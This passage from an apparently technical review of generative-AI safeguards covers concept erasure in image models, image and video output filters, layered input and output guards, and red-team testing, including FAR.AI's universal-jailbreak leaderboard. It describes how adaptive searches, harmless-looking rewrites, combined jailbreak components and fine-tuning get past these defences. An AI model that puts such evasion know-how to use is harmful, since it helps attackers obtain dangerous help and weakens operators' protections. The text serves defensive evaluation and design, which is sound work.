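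$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. Training needs only the name of the concept and no pictures:

1. The developer makes a copy of the model to edit and freezes the original.
2. The edited model partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt.
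3. The frozen model predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the name.
4. The software combines the two predictions into the target above.
5. It adjusts the edited model so that its prediction for the name moves towards the target, and repeats this 1,000 times.

Suppose that, for one value in the image, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. With η at 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Before the edit, ordinary guidance with α at 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After the edit, it gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided the prediction without the name stays the same, so asking for the concept pushes the image away from it.

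The developer also chooses which weights to edit. Changing only the cross-attention layers mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. Nudity can appear without anyone asking for it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers to remove it. On 4,703 test prompts, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on filtered data at great expense, produced 417.

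Stronger erasure did more damage to harmless subjects. The second column below shows how far nudity fell, and the third how far a classifier's accuracy fell on pictures of ten ordinary objects:

| η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

When Gandikota and colleagues erased each of the ten objects in turn, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Churches were the hardest to erase. The edited model often left off only the crosses, and the classifier still recognised 54% of the buildings as churches.

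Subjects that resemble the erased one are a more demanding test. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased objects such as cats, then asked for the same thing by another name, such as "kitten", and for similar animals, such as tigers. An automatic classifier recognised the requested subject in these shares of the pictures:

| Model | Erased subject | Same subject, other name | Similar harmless subject |
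|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE, which calculates the new weights directly instead of training them, did little damage to similar subjects but erased the least. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, erased far more than ESD with about the same damage to similar subjects. With artists' styles, however, Receler reduced the recognition of similar artists from 69.0% to 22.8%, while ESD reduced it to 40.3%.

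*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods of erasing concepts from image models on 206 concepts. Most did noticeably worse when the prompt described the concept without naming it, which suggests that they had mainly broken the link between the name and the image. The edited models also became more biased towards depicting men and white people, to varying degrees.

Gandikota and colleagues had expected erasure to hold even when users have the weights, but later studies, including *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that erased concepts can often be recovered. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the edit. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then trained the model on pictures of a dog. The attack success rate for guns rose from 2% to 24% with ESD, but only from 0% to 6%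 with their own method, which avoids editing the parts of the model that later training tends to preserve. They acknowledge that no such method can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased subject.

Erasure has become much faster. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one A100. *Obliviate* (2026) applies ESD's negative guidance to models that generate images token by token, and again finds that stronger guidance lowers image quality.

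### Checking finished images and video

A check on the finished image works regardless of how the user obtained it. Stable Diffusion came with an early example, which Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had to work out from its code because nobody had documented it. The filter used CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. It blacked out an image x if

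$$\cos\big(e(x),c_i\big)>\tau_i\quad\text{for any } i=1,\dots,17$$

where e(x) is the image's embedding, cᵢ the embedding of a forbidden concept and τᵢ that concept's threshold. Three further concepts made the filter stricter when an image resembled them.

The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by trying a list of candidates, and found that all 17 concerned nudity or sex. The three extra concepts described children. The filter therefore did not check for violence or gore, even in images of children. A company that relied on it could not easily tell that it needed another filter for those.

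The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to catch. One embedding summarises the whole picture, so explicit content in a small part of a busy scene may not raise the score above the threshold. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of the image separately. False alarms could be arbitrary. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead.

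The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit material. Current services disclose more about their design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe much the same layers:

1. Classifiers help to keep harmful material out of the training data.
2. Further classifiers check a request before it reaches the image generator, and the system refuses those that break the rules.
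3. A multimodal reasoning model checks all the text and images passed to the generator.
4. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

Checking both the input and the output with a model that can reason about context should avoid many of the old filter's mistakes, but not all. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that the security company Mindgard used a harmless-looking prompt to get gruesome images from ChatGPT.

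Video is harder to check because the harm may depend on the order of events, or on how the sound fits the picture. Jiang and colleagues sent their harmful requests to Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator with its own safeguards, and obtained the intended harmful video 34% of the time. Three generators with public weights produced it between 73% and 92% of the time. Seedance's rate was at least 36% for every combination of inputs that included text and at most 21% for the others. A video counted as a success only if it showed the intended harm, so Seedance may have scored lower without text because it follows written instructions more closely, and not because its safeguards handle images and sound better.

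The same study suggests that automatic output checks for video are still unreliable. Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge the 32,592 generated videos, but all three agreed on only 62% of them and they sometimes missed harm that came from picture and sound together. Three human experts agreed on 96%, so the researchers used their verdicts instead, but a live service can't have three people watch every video before releasing it.

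## Combining defences across stages

No defence described so far stops every attack, so operators usually run several. A second defence helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Suppose each of two defences misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the second defence only adds expense and false alarms.

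Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that get past two layers reading the same prompt as

$$P=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses alone, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two guards above, P is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of only 0.2 raises the share from 1% to 2.8%.

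Different guards' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the same disguise can fool several of them. *DecipherGuard* (2025), which deals with business chatbots, found that the two existing guardrails that were best at catching plainly worded harmful prompts both caught far fewer once the prompts were disguised. The two may have missed different prompts, but a builder can't assume so.

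### The CASCADE study

Luo and Han tested combinations more systematically than anyone before them, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. They assumed an attacker who sends single messages and sees only the model's replies. They sorted the attacks into five groups, gave every attack in a group the same number of tries (between 5 and 80 per goal), and chose five effective attacks to represent the rest. They then discarded the defences that most worsened answers to ordinary instructions, and tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Finally, they combined the best defences from different stages, weighing safety against answer quality, memory use and delay.

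The table shows the main results within each stage. Both columns give average relative changes. Any guard in a combination can block a request.

| Stage | Defence | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | 0.8% |
| Input guard | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 70.1% | 6.7% |
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | 9.6% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | 7.0% |
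| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| Input guard | All three | 94.2% | 9.9% |
| Prompt modification | Self-reminder, then refusal examples | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| Prompt modification | Refusal examples, then self-reminder | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | 4.1% |
| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | 6.8% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | 7.4% |
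| Output guard | Those two and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 8.9% |

Prompt modification did worst by a wide margin. Its best combination cut attack success by less than a third and lowered answer quality more than any of the guards in the table. Prompt Guard 2 seems to offer the best trade-off, since it is tiny but more than halved attack success and barely affected the answers.

A third input guard helped much more than a third output guard. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to the other two input guards raised the reduction from 86.7% to 94.2%, while adding GuardReasoner to the output pair raised it from 83.7% to 86.7%. The three input guards work in quite different ways. Prompt Guard 2 detects attempts to override instructions, WildGuard is trained on a fixed set of harms, and gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy. The three output guards were all trained on labelled examples to detect harmful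 exchanges, which may be why the third caught so little that the others had missed.

### How far the layers fail together

Luo and Han's figures allow a rough test of independence. The combination they recommend for answer quality uses the input pair that cuts attack success by 82.3% and the output pair that cuts it by 83.7%. If the two pairs failed independently, the combined reduction would be

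$$1-(1-0.823)(1-0.837)\approx 0.971$$

or 97.1%. Luo and Han measured 94.6%. That looks close, but 5.4% of the original attack success remained instead of 2.9%, nearly twice as much. Putting the same numbers into Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula gives a correlation of about 0.18, so it doesn't take much shared weakness to produce a gap of this size.

The same calculation for combinations within a stage gives mixed results:

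| Combination | Cut if failures were independent | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard (output) | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner (output) | 96.8% | 86.7% |

With three output guards combined, attacks succeeded about four times as often as they would have if the guards had failed independently. The perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 together did better than independent guards would, even though the filter alone cut attack success by only 19.2%. A filter that stopped one of the five attacks completely and none of the others would achieve about the same reduction.

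That example also shows why the multiplication is only a guide. The percentages are averages over different attacks, so they don't show which attacks each guard stops. Suppose there are two attacks, and each of two guards always stops one and never stops the other. Each guard has an average reduction of 50%, so the formula gives 75% for the pair. The actual reduction is 50% if both guards stop the same attack and 100% if they stop different ones. Luo and Han also count a goal as lost if any of the attacker's tries succeeds, and reductions measured that way can't simply be multiplied, even when the guards' errors on single prompts are independent.

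### The three recommended set-ups

Luo and Han recommend a different combination for each of three priorities. Size is the guards' total number of parameters, a rough measure of the memory they need.

| Priority | Input guards | Prompt change | Output guards | Cut in attack success | Quality loss | Size | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
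| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

Attacks succeed 2.6% of the time with the safety set-up, compared with 5.4% with the quality set-up, but the safety set-up makes the user wait 1.7 seconds longer. GuardReasoner's written reasoning probably explains much of the delay. The memory set-up adds no delay, presumably because the main model never runs when a guard blocks the prompt. It is less safe than the quality set-up and gives worse answers, but it needs only a fifth of the memory.

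Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were old, so Luo and Han repeated the test on two small models from 2026 with 200 harmful goals, few of which had been in the first set. They also sent both models XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Neither model had refused any of these prompts without the added defences.

| Model | Set-up | Cut in attack success | Change in quality | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
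| GPT-5.4-mini | Safety | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Answer quality | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Memory | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Safety | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Answer quality | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Memory | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The reductions held up well on the newer models. A false positive rate of 8% means that 20 of 250 prompts were refused. Luo and Han describe these as extreme borderline cases, such as a request for a fictional character's credit card details. XSTest consists almost entirely of such cases, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

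The memory set-up refused only three XSTest prompts but lowered answer quality the most. A guard that reads only the prompt can lower answer quality only by blocking prompts, so this set-up must have refused a fair number of ordinary instructions. Judged on XSTest alone, it would have seemed the least intrusive of the three.

The study also leaves out attacks that build up over several messages, and defences that retrain the model or read its activations. Luo and Han chose the best defences for each stage separately, so they may have missed two mediocre ones that work well together. More seriously, they chose the attacks for their success against undefended models and did not adjust any of them to get past the guards.

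### Stacks under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did make that adjustment. They defended Vicuna with seven layers: a windowed perplexity filter, a statistic for unusual tokens, two linear probes that read the prompt's activations, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automatic search looked for a fluent prompt that would get past whichever defence it faced. They ran each search three times.

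The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no defence. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the vote reduced it to 65%, while each of the other five layers left it between 72% and 75%. One of the probes had blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their plain wording but blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search produced.

With the guard model in place, there was almost nothing left for the other layers to stop. The full stack let through 2.3% of attacks, which is too close to the guard's 3% to count as an improvement. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard and attacked the remaining layers together:

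| Layers | Best single layer | Predicted from the parts | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token statistic and vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |

The prediction counts a request as lost only if the attack had beaten every layer separately. It overestimated the protection each time, and none of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. This differs from Luo and Han's results, where a second guard always helped, but most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers did nothing against this attack even when used alone.

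Combined defences still refuse harmless requests. With no other layers, the guard model and Vicuna itself refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. The seven-layer stack refused 83. The refusals of the separate layers add up to only 60, so the stack refused 23 prompts that every layer had accepted on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the two layers that change what the model generates, which together cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a sample from OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

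The 3% attack success rate against the guard model also depended on the type of attack. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the requests got past the guard 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries. The same method succeeded only 22% of the time against undefended Vicuna, so the guard stopped very little. The rewritten requests looked harmless, unlike the earlier prompts, which were recognisable as jailbreaks.

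Choosing layers by measuring which ones fail on the same requests proved difficult. Two runs of the same attack on undefended Vicuna succeeded on similar sets of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers clearly exceeded that figure. Some requests are easier to get answered, whatever the defence. This may also explain part of the gap in the CASCADE figures, in which case replacing one guard with another would not close it.

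On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, the full stack let through none of 300 attacks. It also refused every harmless test prompt, half of which Llama 2 had answered on its own. Both models are small and old, and the attacks were all single messages, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial service would perform. The advice to test the assembled system is still sound, especially since attackers can also break a stack's layers one at a time.

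### Order and budget

Running lightweight checks first saves little compute if every request that passes them goes on to a more compute-intensive one, because nearly all traffic is harmless and passes. Anthropic avoids this with its probe and classifier by sending only flagged exchanges to the more intensive check, but this also changes which exchanges get through.

Suppose a cheap check A misses 10% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, while a costly check B misses 10% and flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

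| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused | Traffic that B must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 10% | 1% | All |
| Either check can block | 1% | 5.95% | About 95% |
| B decides on what A flags | 19% | 0.05% | About 5% |
| The same, with a lower threshold for A | 10.9% | 0.1% | About 10% |

In the last row, A misses only 1% of attacks but flags 10% of harmless requests, nearly all of which B clears. The operator can then lower B's threshold as well, which catches more attacks but brings back some of the false alarms. Blocking only when both checks flag a request suits a large service. Letting either check block makes more sense where attacks are common or a missed one would be very harmful.

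Delay depends on where a check runs. Guards that read only the prompt can work in parallel, or while the main model begins its answer, as long as the operator holds back the text until they finish. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares the same guards at two stages of a robot's processing, perception and then planning. Llama Guard's relative delay was 0.02 to 0.06 at perception and 0.30 to 0.88 at planning. A check that takes in more information isn't necessarily better to put last. Giving Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the text made it less accurate, and the share of attacks that got past it at planning rose from 44% to 66%.

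Layers that change the prompt need more care because their order affects the result. Guards should normally read the user's original text, before the software adds reminders or altered copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their input checks in that order and warn that rearranging the same components creates a different system. Swapping the order of Luo and Han's two prompt changes increased the reduction in attack success from 21.9% to 30.5%.

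Defences combine better when they fail for different reasons. According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), a trained guard is weakest against attacks that its training data doesn't cover, while a model that judges a prompt by its meaning can fail when the attacker hides the prompt's purpose. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that an added instruction depends on the main model obeying it, but a check on the answer does not. Two guards fine-tuned on the same public datasets are therefore a weaker combination than a guard that reads the exchange paired with a probe that reads activations, or a trained guard paired with a model that applies a written policy.

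### Refusals by the model and by the API

A company that buys access to a model through an API, the interface its software uses to send requests, already gets several layers of the provider's defences. Artificial Analysis's December 2026 safety index distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's API filter, but its headline score for a proprietary model combines the two.

An open-weight model that scores lower may only lack a filter, which the buyer could add. Two proprietary models with the same score may also carry different risks, because one may depend mostly on its API filter while the other would refuse most of the same requests without one. A new way past the filter would do more harm with the first model.

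The bank can't easily measure this overlap from outside, because when the API blocks a request before the model runs, nobody sees how the model would have responded. Only the provider can turn off the filter to check. The bank can still record which kind of refusal it receives, since a change in the mix may mean that the provider has altered its filter or that a customer has found a way past it.

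### Choices for three kinds of operator

A frontier developer can defend at every stage, for example by combining refusal training with a probe and an exchange classifier arranged like Anthropic's. It can also keep some types of attack out of each layer's training data to test whether the layers fail together on unfamiliar attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that existing methods make a large difference. In its tests of whether models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI published the results with a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already run in production.

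The bank should add layers that do something the provider's don't. The provider has no reason to block questions about a competitor's loans or a request for another customer's details, so a guard that applies the bank's own policy is more useful than a second general filter. Prompt Guard 2 is small enough to run on every message, and an output guard that also checks the prompt would catch some of what it misses. This pair isn't among Luo and Han's recommendations, so the bank would have to measure it on its own traffic. Blocking obvious attacks before they reach the provider also helps, because the provider may otherwise count them against the bank's account. The bank could try a self-reminder too, but should drop it if refusals of harmless requests rise more than attack success falls.

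A company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't have a provider's filter to rely on, and the model it chose may have weak refusals. It needs at least a guard on the exchange, preferably from a different developer than the main model, and it can add a probe because it has access to the activations. If it can run only one layer, the guard is the better choice, though the 19% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack is a reason not to rely on it for anything very dangerous. If the company has more memory, Luo and Han's quality set-up is a reasonable starting point, but its guards total 35 billion parameters and could easily need more memory than the model they protect.

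## Testing a defence and repairing it after a bypass

An operator that has combined its layers of defence still has to test the whole system and repair it when someone gets past it. Test results are easy to misread because the same system can look almost unbreakable or fairly weak, depending on how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failures.

### What to settle before the first attack

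Testers should write down the harmful goals before they start, because it is tempting to drop awkward ones after seeing the results. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, also recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a violation. A clear definition helps because harmful code can look much like useful code, and coding is one of the most common legitimate uses of AI.

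Some requests are harmful only because of the purpose the user states. An attacker can leave out the purpose and get the same answer without a jailbreak, so these requests are a poor test of safeguards. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues prepared 180 technical goals where the information itself is dangerous, and had outside experts review them. They added 180 less technical requests with obvious harmful intent. The experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives goals, so the researchers also checked that the models refused nearly all of those when asked plainly.

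The plan also has to state how many attempts and how much money the attacker has, and what they can see. A customer attacking the bank's assistant sees only its replies, whereas someone attacking an open-weight model can read its activations. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major deployment separately, because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. The bank's assistant therefore needs its own test, even if the provider already has results for its own chat service.

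The judge can distort the result considerably. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a success only when all three criteria were met. They compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If a share t of attacks really succeeds, a judge with those error rates reports

$$0.764\,t+0.023\,(1-t)$$

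The judge reports a 2.3% success rate when no attack succeeds and 39% when half succeed. People can't use such a judge to tell a 1% success rate from zero unless they check the successes it reports.

Systems can be compared fairly only if the same judge scores every response. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that does this. It measures the share of safe answers to harmful requests with and without jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "resilience gap", so a system that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points. The gap can mislead on its own, because a system that falls from 40% to 35% has a gap of only five points but was unsafe even without jailbreaks.

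To measure over-refusal, testers should also run a set of harmless requests with the same thresholds as the attacks.

### One attempt and many

The average success rate per attempt is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{n=1}^{N}I(Q_{d,n})$$

where D is again the set of harmful goals, N the number of attempts at each, and I the judge's verdict (1 for a success, 0 otherwise). An attacker usually needs only one success per goal, so the chance of succeeding within N attempts is often more relevant. If each attempt at goal d succeeds independently with probability p_d, the expected share of goals that fall is

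$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big[1-(1-p_d)^N\big]$$

When all goals are equally hard, this is simply 1 − (1 − p)^N. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. The table adds what fifty independent attempts would achieve at those rates:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, fifty | Biological, one attempt | Biological, fifty |
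|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

On chemical weapons, an attacker is about four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt, but less than twice as likely in fifty. A success rate that seems negligible for one message may offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

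Real attempts aren't independent, however, and the error can go either way. Goals differ in difficulty, and someone who fails ten times with one technique will probably fail the eleventh time too. On the other hand, an attacker can learn from refusals. All the following assumptions start from the same 1.4%:

| Assumption | Success within fifty attempts |
|---|---|
| 1.4% of goals always fall and the rest never do | 1.4% |
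| Half the goals have a 2.8% chance per attempt, the rest none | 38% |
| Every attempt has an independent 1.4% chance | 51% |
| The chance starts at 1.4% and doubles after every ten failures | 99% |

An operator therefore can't predict the result of fifty attempts from the single-attempt rate. The tester has to make the fifty attempts, or at least enough to see whether the success rate is levelling off.

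Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 shows that real attempts can be far from independent. In it, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, a participant who sent only 11 would have had about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 26% of participants had any success, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in skill and from people reusing techniques that worked.

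### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A static test sends prompts prepared in advance, regardless of how the target replies. Timm and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker repeatedly queries the target and revises the prompt based on the results. They still count an attack as static if a language model rewrites the request once without seeing the target's response, or if the attacker sends a scripted follow-up message.

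Static tests are quick and repeatable, and they run the same attacks on every model. A poor result is strong evidence that a defence is weak, but a good result is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the developer may have trained on those attacks or similar ones. Researchers also often choose attacks that worked on undefended models, which doesn't show how the attacks might change to get past a particular guard. For example, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes stopped most plainly worded requests but none of the adapted ones.

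In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past most of the published defences they tested, even though the original evaluations of most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

Defenders can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker's search as a race in which the attacker may give up or alert security staff before finding a way in. Suppose an operator closes an account after ten blocked attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 13% chance of succeeding before closure and would need about eight accounts on average. At 5.7% per attempt, the chance would rise to 44% and the average would fall to about two accounts.

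This argument assumes that the operator detects the failed attempts and acts on them. It is also weaker when attackers can practise elsewhere, for example on another service that uses the same safeguards. Once one person has done the work of finding a universal jailbreak, many others can reuse it. Making attackers spend more effort and time therefore helps most when the operator can repair the hole before the technique spreads.

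### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures that cost directly for a standard kind of attacker. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most of them from public sources. The blocks include 23 ways of presenting the request, along with additions such as personas, encodings and follow-up messages. They can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

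Running every combination on all 360 goals would have been too expensive, so they narrowed the field in stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.
2. A combination that worked on at least half the goals in a domain went on to 24 new goals in that domain.
3. If it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72 of the domain's goals.
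4. They called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of those.

A jailbreak therefore needed to be universal in only one domain to count. The July 2026 results were:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
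| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone was $24.

The two zeros need careful reading. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random trials would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

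$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%$$

So the random test is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations among the 100 million. The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on how long the testers searched.

The zeros on the stronger models are more convincing because an expert chose the combinations. On the other two models, the expert's combinations were universal 12 and 26 times as often as random ones. If the advantage were at least 12-fold on the stronger models too, 500 failures would be as strong evidence as about 6,000 failures of random combinations. The advantage on those models is unknown because there were no successes to compare.

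If the judge missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, a technique would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. Errors probably cluster on particular goals, so the 98% is only a rough guide, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They tested only chat responses, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing cyber misuse with a coding agent that can write and run programs, then having experts judge what it built.

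The main limitation is that all 1,500 combinations were static. Timm and colleagues say static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective. Within days of the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard, so the publisher doesn't treat a zero as proof of safety.

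Random combinations still give builders a good first screen. Across ten pairings of model and domain, the success rates of expert-chosen and random combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the random search was already finding the weakest areas. The search is worth repeating for each new model version. Expert-chosen combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model had a similar number or more.

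### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has used a simpler measure, the time its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The specialists jailbroke the older one in about ten minutes, because a public attack already worked on it. The newer one took them over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

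Protection varied by subject and by company. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a competition with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

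Davies's team had still broken every model it had tried, and its attacks became more sophisticated as defences improved. Davies calls the time needed to break a model a rough metric. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, so an attack that takes this team seven hours could take a beginner weeks, while anyone who obtains the finished technique could repeat it in minutes.

Newer results show the same wide spread, though they are not directly comparable. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The strongest open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of cases. Every closed frontier model did so in fewer than 16%, and the two safest did so in fewer than 1%. Alongside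 four public benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis safety index now includes a test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. None of these figures measures how long a determined specialist would need to break the best current systems.

### Finding and repairing a bypass

Since specialists keep succeeding, the speed of repair matters as well as the strength of the defence. In a simple model, one attacker works continuously and needs F hours to find a new jailbreak, and the operator needs R hours to notice and block it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

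$$\frac{R}{F+R}$$

If each bypass takes seven hours to find and then three days to repair, attackers have a working bypass 91% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour reduces this to 12.5%, without making the original defence any harder to break.

The operator first has to learn about the bypass. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards for Fable 5. A monitor that runs after the answer has gone out adds no delay, so it can use a larger model and compare conversations that a live filter checks separately. It runs too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but if the operator has kept the logs, it can provide the examples needed to block the next one.

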